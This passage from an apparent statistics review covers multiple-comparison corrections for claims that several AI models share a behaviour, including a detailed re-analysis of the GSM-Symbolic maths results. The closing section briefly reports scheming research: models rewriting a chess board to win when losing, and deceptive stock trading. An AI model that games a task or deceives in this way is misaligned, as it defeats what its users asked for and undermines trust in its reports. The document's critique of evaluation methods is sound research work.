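| Method | Errors, independent datasets | Errors, partly correlated datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Counting significant results | 96.3% | 94.3% |
| Fisher version | 2.1% | 23.4% |
| Bonferroni version | 0.1% | 4.6% |

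For independent datasets, theory predicts error rates of 99.4% for counting and about 5% for each of the other two methods. The reported figures are all lower, so their exact values deserve little weight. The rise in the Fisher version's error rate to 23.4% is more informative. Moderate correlations caused it, 0.2 in one group of 33 datasets and 0.5 in another, with the remaining 34 datasets independent.

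On real data, the limit could be lower or higher than the count of significant results. One sentiment classifier was significantly better than another in ten of 12 comparisons, but many of the comparisons shared test data, and the Bonferroni version supported only six. In a comparison of two grammatical parsers on seven independent kinds of text, only two results were significant, but the Fisher version supported five. The five non-significant p-values were all between 0.08 and 0.17. None is convincing alone, but five such values would be unlikely if the parsers were equally good on all five kinds of text.

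Dror and colleagues also used Holm's procedure, which compares the same multiplied p-values with 0.05 to identify the datasets that pass. They compared two systems for labelling parts of speech in 23 languages and, with this procedure, identified six in which a system called MIMICK was supposedly better. But their accuracy figures show that the other system was better in three of the six (Tamil, Basque and Indonesian). If only results in MIMICK's favour count, the same test supports a claim of at least three languages. A claim that several models share a behaviour likewise needs p-values that are small only when the effect is in the claimed direction.

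### Estimating the share of models

A lower limit can be far below the true number, especially when each model's test is weak. An analyst who wants a best estimate can instead correct the share of flagged models for the test's errors. Let π be the share of models that have the behaviour, and let power be the probability that the test flags a model that has it. Some flags come from these models and others are false, so on average

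share flagged = π × power + (1 − π) × noise rate

Solving for π gives

π = (share flagged − noise rate) / (power − noise rate)

For a significance test, the noise rate is the false-positive rate, usually 5%. Suppose a test with a noise rate of 9.2% and a power of 80% flags six of 12 models. The estimated share of models that show the behaviour is (0.50 − 0.092) / (0.80 − 0.092) = 58%, or about seven models. The test has probably missed more models than it has falsely flagged.

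Control prompts can provide the noise rate, but estimating power requires models known to have the behaviour, such as models trained to show it. If those models show the behaviour more strongly than ordinary ones, the power estimate will be too high and the estimate of π too low. When power is only slightly higher than the noise rate, the formula divides by a number close to zero, and the estimate of π becomes useless.

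Extending the estimate to untested models requires an assumption about how the researchers chose the tested ones. The simplest is that they drew them at random from a defined population, such as all models released in a given year. A weaker assumption also suffices: a model's chance of being in the panel doesn't depend on whether it has the behaviour. This might hold for a panel of small, freely downloadable models if the behaviour is a habit that comes from web text, but it is unlikely to hold if the behaviour is a weakness that disappears as models grow. The noise rate and power must also apply to the untested models.

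### The claim about reworded maths problems

A dispute about how well LLMs do school mathematics shows how much the conclusion can depend on the test. GSM8K is a popular set of short word problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) suspected that LLMs had seen some GSM8K questions during training. They turned 100 of the questions into templates with changeable names and numbers, and generated 50 variants of each. They then compared 25 models' scores on the 100 originals with their scores on 50 sets of 100 variants.

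Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that "the performance of all models drops on GSM-Symbolic". They hypothesised that current LLMs cannot reason logically and instead imitate the solutions in their training data. But three models in their table did slightly or much better on the variants. In the text, they make the weaker claim that a model's original score was often more than one standard deviation from its average variant score, usually above it, and they give a count of 21 out of 25 models.

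One standard deviation is a lenient cut-off. If the originals were just another random set of questions, each model would have about a 16% chance of scoring that far above its average on them, so about four of the 25 models would do so. Twenty-one did, but all 25 models answered the same 100 originals, so nearly every model would appear to decline if those questions happened to be a little easier than the variants.

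In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues report a one-sample t-test, which was significant for the vast majority of the models they applied it to. This test treats the score on the originals as exact. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, scored 88.0% on the originals and averaged 82.1% on the 50 variant sets, with a standard deviation of 3.38 points between sets. The average of 50 sets has a standard error of 3.38/√50 = 0.48 points, so the drop of 5.9 points appears to be about 12 standard errors. But the score on the originals comes from a single set. If single sets typically vary by 3.38 points, the drop is only about 1.7 standard deviations.

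### The objection

Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov raised this kind of objection in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025). They compared each model's two scores with Fisher's exact test, which allows for chance in both. At the 5% level, three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference.

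Two of those four significant results are doubtful. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' table, five base models have the same average score and standard deviation on the variants as their versions trained to follow instructions. Two different models are unlikely to match this closely, so one model's result may have been copied into both rows. The affected pairs include Gemma-7b, which appears to lose 24.4 points, and Llama3-8b, which appears to gain 13.6. When other researchers reran the models in 2026, Gemma-7b lost 0.3 points and Llama-3-8B lost 7.6.

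Ivanova and colleagues also tested whether the models declined as a group. To avoid counting related models separately, they used only the largest recent model from each of seven families, then repeated the test with the smallest. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and checks whether the declines outweigh the gains. The one-sided p-values were 0.023 for the large models and 0.039 for the small ones, which they called weak evidence of a decline. The test checks for a general tendency but doesn't show how many models declined.

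Even a real decline might not be a failure of reasoning. In the template that Mirzadeh and colleagues published as an example, the original question has 62 toys, but the variants have between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models made mistakes when adding numbers of different lengths, and used this to estimate that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic in that question right 82.1% of the time with the published ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is most of the model's 5.9-point drop. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. We can't tell from one template how much larger numbers contribute across all 100 templates.

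Another claim in the same paper held up much better. Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant remarks to the problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average, and models often subtracted those five. Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse on these problems than on the originals. The multiplier in the partial conjunction test is 1 when u equals n, so this result supports a claim about every model tested. But three of the pairs also have identical rows for these problems, so the claim is secure for about 22 models.

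### The authors' reply

Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. Ivanova and colleagues treated each answer as a random draw with the same probability of success. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that a model that truly understood a question would answer every version of it correctly, and one that didn't would fail every version. They compare this to a student who can do all the primary-school questions on a test and none of the secondary-school ones, and so scores 50% every time, with no random variation.

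They checked this on variants in which only the names had changed, so larger numbers could not have caused the failures. Gemma2-9b sometimes failed these variants even when it had answered the original correctly. This shows, without a significance test, that the model is not an ideal reasoner in their sense. But it doesn't show that the model did worse overall, because changing the names can make a model miss some questions it had answered correctly and correctly answer others it had missed, with no change in its average score.

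The reply is right that questions differ in difficulty, and ignoring this made Ivanova and colleagues' test too cautious. They noted that scores on the 50 variant sets varied less than their assumption predicted, and suggested that questions from the same template were the reason. They had no results for individual questions, so they couldn't correct for it.

Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations in Gemma2-9b-it's written answers and found that 98.9% were right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. This small gap grows when a problem has several steps. If a problem takes four calculations, the probability of getting them all right falls from 95.7% to 93.4%. That would account for 2.3 points of the reported 7.9-point drop.

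### The 2026 re-analysis

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the 25 models again, leaving out OpenAI's four and one of Microsoft's. For each model they fitted a regression in which every template has its own difficulty:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × (1 if the question is a variant) + template effect

A negative b means the model does worse on a template's variants than on its original. The p-values come from resampling whole templates 2,000 times, so they account for uncertainty from the choice of questions.

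Eight of the 20 models individually showed a significant decline, and none showed a significant increase. Długosz and colleagues then tested these eight with four other prompt formats. Each prompt contains eight worked examples. Depending on the format, the solutions are written in plain language, in plain language under fixed headings, in computer code, or in code with the same structure.

| Model | Change on variants (points) | p-value | Other formats with a significant decline |
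|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | −20.3 | <0.001 | Both plain-language formats |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | −7.6 | 0.013 | Simple code, barely |
| gemma-2-9b | −7.9 | 0.024 | None |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | −8.5 | 0.025 | None |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B | −7.6 | 0.026 | None |
| gemma-2b | −7.0 | 0.030 | Simple plain language |
| Mathstral-7B-v0.1 | −6.9 | 0.042 | None |
| gemma-7b-it | −8.2 | 0.043 | None |

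For five of the eight models, the effect is therefore no longer significant under any of the four alternative formats, though some of the estimates remained large. Gemma-7b-it still fell by 6.4 points with simple code (p = 0.066), and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 by 5.8 points with the structured plain-language format (p = 0.147). If each test had a 50% chance of detecting a real decline and the four tests were independent, all four would miss it 6% of the time. With a 25% chance, all four would miss it 32% of the time.

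Some weakening was also to be expected because Długosz and colleagues chose the eight models for their significant results. Models chosen this way have often had some bad luck that exaggerated their declines, and that luck would not carry over to a new test. The two plain-language formats also lowered Meta-Llama-3-8B's score on the originals from 55% to 21% and 16%, and the model gave many empty answers, so its smaller decline in those formats means little.

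Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals. When they added the size of the numbers to the regression, the effect of being a variant remained significant for four of the eight models under the original prompt. Larger numbers seem to explain much of the decline for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, because adjusting for them raised its estimated odds of a correct answer on a variant from 33% to 59% of its odds on an original. For gemma-2b, the adjustment raised this figure only from 42% to 49%, so the effect was no longer significant even though its size had changed little. Phi-2's decline disappeared when it wrote code for a computer to run, which suggests that its main problem was arithmetic.

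### How many of the 20 models decline

The 20 p-values support very different counts depending on the method. Eight are below 0.05. The Bonferroni version of the partial conjunction test supports only the claim that at least one model shows the behaviour. For "at least two", it multiplies the second smallest p-value by 19, which gives 19 × 0.013 = 0.25. Halving the p-values to test only for declines would still leave 0.12. The Fisher version gives 0.025 for "at least six", but it requires independent p-values, and these are not independent because the models come from only four developers and answered the same questions.

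A best estimate depends heavily on the power of the individual tests. With 40% of the models flagged and a 5% false-positive rate, the prevalence formula gives these results:

| Power of each test | Estimated share of models that decline |
|---|---|
| 100% | (0.40 − 0.05) / (1.00 − 0.05) = 37% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 40% | 100% |

The tests probably did not have high power. The published changes and p-values imply a standard error of about 3.5 points for a typical model's change, so a true decline of seven points would be significant about half the time, and a true decline of five points about 30% of the time. If all 20 models had a true decline of five points, about six would show a significant decline on average.

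The margin of error is also wide. Even if the models were independent, eight out of 20 would be compatible with a long-run flagging rate anywhere from 19% to 64%. That range means that 15% to 62% of models decline if the test has full power, and 31% to 100% if it has half power. The estimate also depends on what counts as a decline, because the test would almost never detect a decline of one point.

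The re-analysis therefore shows that the experiment did not demonstrate a decline in every model, or even in most of them individually. It also weakens the inference from a decline to an inability to reason, because larger numbers and the prompt format explain part of the decline in some models. The other 12 models may still have been affected, since 19 of the 20 scored lower on the variants and the average drop across the panel was 5.3 points. A modest decline in most of the models remains quite possible, but it is also possible that the 100 originals happened to be easier for all of them.

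Separating these explanations would take more original questions rather than more variants of the same ones, because each template has only one original and most of the uncertainty comes from those 100 originals. Using 400 of the 1,319 questions in GSM8K's test set would roughly halve the standard error and raise the chance of detecting a five-point decline from about 30% to 80%. The new templates would also have to keep the numbers in the same range as the originals, or a decline could still reflect harder arithmetic rather than poorer reasoning.

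## Searching many behaviours: false discoveries and selective reporting

Researchers often examine many behaviours and write up the one that looks most widely shared. In the 12-model example, no model has any of the 200 behaviours, but if the test's errors are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one behaviour is flagged in four or more models. The chance is 38% for five or more models and 5% for six or more.

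Analysing each behaviour in several ways widens the search. A researcher who tries three prompts, two graders and three cut-offs has 18 ways to analyse each behaviour, or 3,600 analyses for 200 behaviours. These analyses overlap, so their chances of error are not independent, but each is another chance to mistake noise for a pattern. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), an LLM labelled texts by their stance on abortion, and the share it labelled "against" ranged from 37.1% to 53.9% depending on the prompt. With a cut-off of 50%, the choice of prompt alone would determine the result.

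The researcher can also search over groups of models. Noise would give about 17 of the 200 behaviours three or more flags. The panel contains 220 groups of three models, and the researcher can often find a description that fits one of them, such as "small models trained for coding". The claim that all such models share the behaviour would then match the table perfectly, even though every flag is an error.

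### Any false finding, or a small share of them

The family-wise error rate is the probability that a study reports at least one false finding. The Bonferroni correction keeps this rate at or below 5% by comparing each p-value with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests. For 200 behaviours, the threshold is 0.00025. A behaviour with six flags passes (p = 0.00023), but one with five flags does not (p = 0.0024).

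Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and rejects at least as many null hypotheses. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The gain is small when few behaviours are real. In this example, a behaviour with five flags would pass only after 179 others had.

A permutation test can also control the family-wise error rate. The analyst shuffles each model's flags among the behaviours, records the highest number of flags for any behaviour, and repeats this many times. A real count is significant if no more than 5% of the shuffled tables have a maximum at least as high. If some behaviours are near-duplicates, the analyst can shuffle them as a block so that the maximum reflects the overlap, whereas Bonferroni counts each duplicate as a separate test.

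Strict control makes real effects harder to detect. *Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons* (2025) cites simulations in which keeping the family-wise error rate at 5% over ten comparisons reduced power to below 60%. That loss of power may be acceptable before publicly accusing a developer of something. In a list of behaviours to investigate further, a few false entries do little harm, so it is usually better to control the false discovery rate. This is the expected share of findings that are false, with the share counted as zero when there are no findings.

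### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard method for controlling the false discovery rate in 1995. To keep the rate at or below 5%:

1. Calculate a p-value for each of the m behaviours and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × k/m.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is at or below this threshold.
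4. Report the k behaviours with the smallest p-values, even if some of them missed their own thresholds.

The rule compares the number of findings with the number expected from noise alone. Among the 200 behaviours, noise would produce an average of about 0.47 with five or more flags. If ten behaviours have five or more flags, the estimated share of false findings is 0.47/10 = 4.7%, and all ten pass. If only nine do, the share is 5.2%, and those with exactly five flags fail.

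The procedure's guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively dependent. Positive dependence roughly means that a small p-value for one behaviour doesn't make small p-values for others less likely. Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli later found a correction that works under any dependence. It divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is 5.88 for 200 tests.

| Flags | p-value | Behaviours that must reach this count, Benjamini-Hochberg | Behaviours that must reach this count, Benjamini-Yekutieli |
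|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.00002 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.00023 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.0024 | 10 | 56 |
| 4 | 0.017 | 69 | Impossible with 200 |

The 5% is an average over repeated studies, so one study's list can contain a much larger share of false findings. If none of the behaviours is real, every finding is false, and the procedure limits the probability of reporting any finding to 5%.

An analyst can also exploit the dependence on k. Suppose one behaviour has five flags and the rest have fewer, so nothing passes. The analyst adds nine behaviours that every model obviously has, such as replying in the language of the question. There are now 209 tests, the five-flag behaviour ranks tenth, and its threshold rises to 0.05 × 10/209 = 0.00239. It passes, although the evidence for it hasn't changed. The guarantee still holds for the whole list, but the only interesting entry may well be noise.

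Holm's procedure has a similar weakness. *Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion* (2025) shows that changing which other algorithms are compared can affect whether two algorithms differ significantly. It also argues that the number of tests should ideally include every variant that developers tried and discarded.

### Lower limits for many behaviours at once

If a behaviour flagged in six models passes one of these corrections, that establishes only that at least one model has it. To claim that more models do, the analyst can calculate a partial conjunction p-value for each behaviour and apply Benjamini-Hochberg to those p-values. When the claim is that at least two models have the behaviour, the least favourable case is that one of the six flags is correct and noise produced the other five.

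| Claim about a behaviour with six flags | p-value | Behaviours that must have a p-value this small |
|---|---|---|
| At least one model has it | 0.00023 | 1 |
| At least two models have it | 0.0017 | 7 |
| At least three models have it | 0.011 | 45 |

If the analyst had chosen this behaviour in advance, six flags would support the claim that at least three models share it. After a search of 200 behaviours, even the claim that at least two models share it requires equally strong evidence for six other behaviours.

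Benjamini, Heller and Yekutieli proposed a procedure in 2009 that doesn't require choosing the number of models beforehand. It first selects behaviours by applying Benjamini-Hochberg to the global null, then uses the threshold from that step to set a lower limit on the number of models for each selected behaviour. If ten behaviours pass, the threshold is 0.0025. A behaviour with six flags then gets a lower limit of two models, and one with five flags gets a limit of one.

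Bogomolov (2021), in *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis*, proved that the procedure also works when the tests within each study are positively dependent, and gave a more conservative version for arbitrary dependence. In a panel of AI models, each model corresponds to a study. Tests of similar behaviours in one model will often be positively dependent, but some will not be, because a model whose replies are too long can't also have replies that are too short. The conservative version covers these cases.

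Related models are a more serious problem, because the procedure assumes that the studies are independent. If related models always receive the same false flags, about nine of the 200 behaviours reach six flags by chance, and an analyst who calculated p-values assuming independence would report them all. The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction wouldn't help, because it requires each p-value to be valid on its own.

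Correcting within each model separately can also mislead. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) applies Benjamini-Hochberg this way to tests of whether a model's preferences are coherent. This suits claims about one model at a time, but combining findings across models can raise the share that are false. Suppose the tests find the same 20 real behaviours in each of 12 models, plus one false one per model. About 5% of each model's findings are false. If the 12 false findings are all different, the list of behaviours found in at least one model has 32 entries, and 37.5% of them are false.

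### Comparing models on one evaluation

The number of tests also grows quickly when researchers compare models with one another. Four models make six pairs, and six independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 26% of the time. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and found a rate of 19.2%. The rate was below 26% because some pairs share a model, so their false positives tend to occur together. The Bonferroni correction reduced the rate to 4.2%.

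The framework separates the difficulty of each question from the quality of each model:

score of model m on question i = overall mean + effect of model m + effect of question i + noise

A single F-test then checks whether all the model effects are zero, and the analyst compares individual pairs only if the result is significant. In the simulation, this test had a false-positive rate of 5.2%.

Mandujano Reyes also applied the framework to six real models on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three still did after a Bonferroni or Holm correction. One of those three was not significant in another version of the analysis, where its p-value was 0.0034 and the threshold was 0.0033. Mandujano Reyes describes the two pairs that lost significance after correction as indistinguishable from noise, but this does not mean that the models in each pair are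 equally good.

Larger leaderboards involve thousands of comparisons. *Tacet* (Abuah, 2026) examined 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark with tasks from 12 software repositories. Ranking all 134 systems requires 8,911 pairwise comparisons. Abuah tested each one twice, first with the 468 tasks that at least one system solved treated as independent, and then with each repository treated as one unit.

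| Procedure | Claims supported, by task | Claims supported, by repository |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7,835 | 6,987 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 7,808 | 6,813 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | 7,361 | 2,038 |
| Holm | 6,616 | 0 |
| Bonferroni | 6,467 | 0 |

With 12 repositories, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0005. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.000006, so no claim can pass, however large the difference. Thousands of claims pass under Benjamini-Hochberg because most pairs are far apart in the ranking, but these easy comparisons are little evidence of differences between adjacent systems. Only two of the 133 comparisons between adjacent systems had p-values below 0.05, even without a correction.

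### Comparisons that no formula counts

All these corrections require the number of tests, which is hard to state when a researcher has read transcripts until something stood out. Suppose the researcher might notice any of 50 quirks, each of which normally appears in 5% of replies. If the quirks occur independently, there is a 76% probability that at least one will appear ten or more times in 100 replies from one model. Testing that quirk on the same 100 replies gives a p-value of 0.028 or less, which doesn't account for the other 49 quirks the researcher could have noticed. The quirk's expected count in 100 new replies is still five.

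Extending the panel until a pattern appears has a similar effect. If every model has a noise rate of 10%, a fixed panel of 12 will produce a significant number of flags for a given behaviour 2.6% of the time. If the researcher instead adds models one by one, up to 12, and checks after each, the chance of a significant result at some point rises to 6.2%. Over 200 behaviours, that is about 12 false findings instead of five.

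Alpha-investing, a sequential method for searches with no fixed end, gives the analyst an error budget that shrinks with each test and grows with each discovery. It works only if the analyst also records the tests that find nothing. In Abuah's simulations with no real effects, an analyst who left those tests out exceeded the intended 5% error rate by the fifth test.

Dropping exceptions can make a mixed result look universal. If seven of 12 models show a behaviour and the researcher excludes the other five as outdated or too small, the researcher can report seven out of seven. Each exclusion may be reasonable, but it would be more convincing if the researcher had made it before seeing the results.

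Researchers can make these errors without being dishonest. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) uses the term "LLM hacking" for false conclusions that result from the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether accidental or deliberate.

### Confirmation on new prompts and models

Retesting on new prompts removes most of the effect of selection. If the laboratory retests every behaviour that got at least four flags, about 3.4 behaviours would be on the shortlist by chance. Each would have a 1.7% chance of getting four or more flags again, so on average only about 0.06 would do so. The correction for multiple comparisons is also milder because it covers only the shortlist. With ten behaviours on the shortlist, the Bonferroni threshold for the second round is 0.005 instead of 0.00025, and five flags are enough to pass.

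*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports false discovery rates of 40% to 95% for existing methods in which an LLM searches another model for patterns of behaviour. Spending half of the queries on the search and half on retesting its findings brought the rate down to about the paper's 10% target, but reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average.

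Their method uses e-values, which measure evidence against a null hypothesis and average at most 1 when it is true. A p-value can be converted with

E = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where the analyst chooses κ between 0 and 1 in advance. The procedure, called e-BH, reports the k behaviours with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which

k × E_(k) / K ≥ 1/α

Here E_(k) is the k-th largest e-value, K is the maximum number of behaviours and α is the target rate. This procedure controls the false discovery rate under any dependence between the behaviours, but converting p-values to e-values makes it much stricter. With κ = 0.5, K = 20 and α = 0.1, a single finding needs an e-value of 200, or a p-value of about 0.000006, whereas Benjamini-Hochberg would accept a p-value of 0.005. Madras and colleagues use a less strict "boosted" version. They also developed a method that adjusts to the number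 of behaviours actually tested, and it found more true behaviours under the same guarantee.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) also separates discovery from confirmation. An LLM reads replies from a model before and after a change and proposes how they differ. A second LLM, which doesn't know which version wrote each reply, tests the proposal on new prompts. When the change edited particular facts stored in a model, an average of 41 out of 135 proposals from one set of prompts passed. Even the differences that passed were mostly weak, since the second LLM, given one reply from each version, ranked the two correctly only about 63% of the time.

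Retesting with new prompts does not correct a grader that misidentifies a behaviour. If the grader wrongly flags each of the 12 models half the time, four or more models will be flagged in 93% of first rounds and 93% of second rounds. Good agreement with human raters does not rule this out. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found that for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". Arawjo recommends estimating the judge's bias from a small set of human labels and correcting the test for it.

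Testing a claim about models in general also requires models that played no part in the search. The laboratory could search families A to C and hold back family D. If the errors are independent, noise will flag all three models in D with probability 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.001, or 0.1%. But if the three are near-copies with the same errors, the probability is about 12%. The laboratory would therefore need to hold back several families to confirm the claim, which leaves fewer models for the search.

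Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose publishing the full procedure in advance and running it on the next suitable model that any developer releases. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on two tasks with no true effect. In one, models had to detect AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020. In the other, models compared the calories in food diaries from two consecutive days, and a result counted as a false effect if the model chose the second day as lower at least 53% of the time.

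False effects did not recur in the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. After Thomas and colleagues preregistered the experiment, six of seven false effects did not recur. Someone who registered on a random day would have waited an average of 14.5 days for the next model. In tests with real effects added to the diaries, the next model detected them about as often as a second run of the same model.

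The failure of 32 of the 44 false effects on the next model should be compared with a chance baseline. In the published results for the diaries, 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration crossed the 53% cut-off, so a configuration picked at random would fail on the next model about 76% of the time. The observed rate was 73%. Most of the original false effects were probably due to chance, and a new test removed the advantage of having selected them. The remaining false-positive rate came from the lenient cut-off. Only two of the 44 reached 59%, the level needed for a one-sided p-value below 0.05. For the reviews, false effects carried over 26% of the time, compared with 12% for a random configuration, so some prompts may have misled more than one model.

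Fixing the list of behaviours in advance makes the number of tests clear, but it excludes any quirk that nobody expected. Researchers can avoid this by exploring freely first and fixing the list before the confirmation round, though they should still report everything they searched. Under the null model, a result of six flags has a probability of 0.02% if the researcher planned that one test, 5% if it was the best of 200, and 57% if it was the best of 3,600 independent analyses. Overlap between analyses would usually lower the 57%. Readers who see only the winning result can't tell which case applies. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) lists failing to report unsuccessful prompts among the practices that make LLM research hard to replicate. Full reporting takes time and makes papers longer, but a table of counts for every behaviour is often enough.

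### Statistical practice in AI evaluation

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers on LLM benchmarks from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Only papers that ran tests could have corrected for multiple tests, so at most 16.0% did.

Two reviewers read only 46 of the papers in the review, and their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review leaves out reports that companies publish themselves and anything since 2024. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) repeats the 16% figure and adds that a missing test does not mean that a reported difference is noise.

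Earlier reviews found higher but still low rates. Abuah cites a 2018 survey of 180 papers on language processing, in which 63 tested for statistical significance and only 36 both named their test and used a correct one. In another survey of 769 machine translation papers from 2010 to 2020, the yearly share that tested for significance never exceeded 65% and fell sharply after 2016.

Claims about alarming behaviour have drawn similar criticism. *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025), compares research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, but didn't work out how often such combinations would arise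 by chance. The excitement faded after Herbert Terrace recorded a chimpanzee's sessions in full and found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

Summerfield and colleagues find that work on scheming also relies on selected transcripts and often has no control condition. They argue that "perfect behaviour is not an adequate null hypothesis", since random variation alone will sometimes make a model misbehave. One study they discuss reported that models hack the game when losing at chess. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as strong evidence. The figure for DeepSeek R1 was 8%, and the study's definition of a hack included unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones.

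Summerfield and colleagues also credit the field with sharing code and data, and note that some authors had already qualified their claims. For example, a study of deceptive stock trading described its single scenario as an existence proof and drew no conclusion about how common the behaviour is. Summerfield and colleagues recommend that researchers who present a striking example also report how often the behaviour occurred and under what conditions. The institute's later cheating evaluation reports both.
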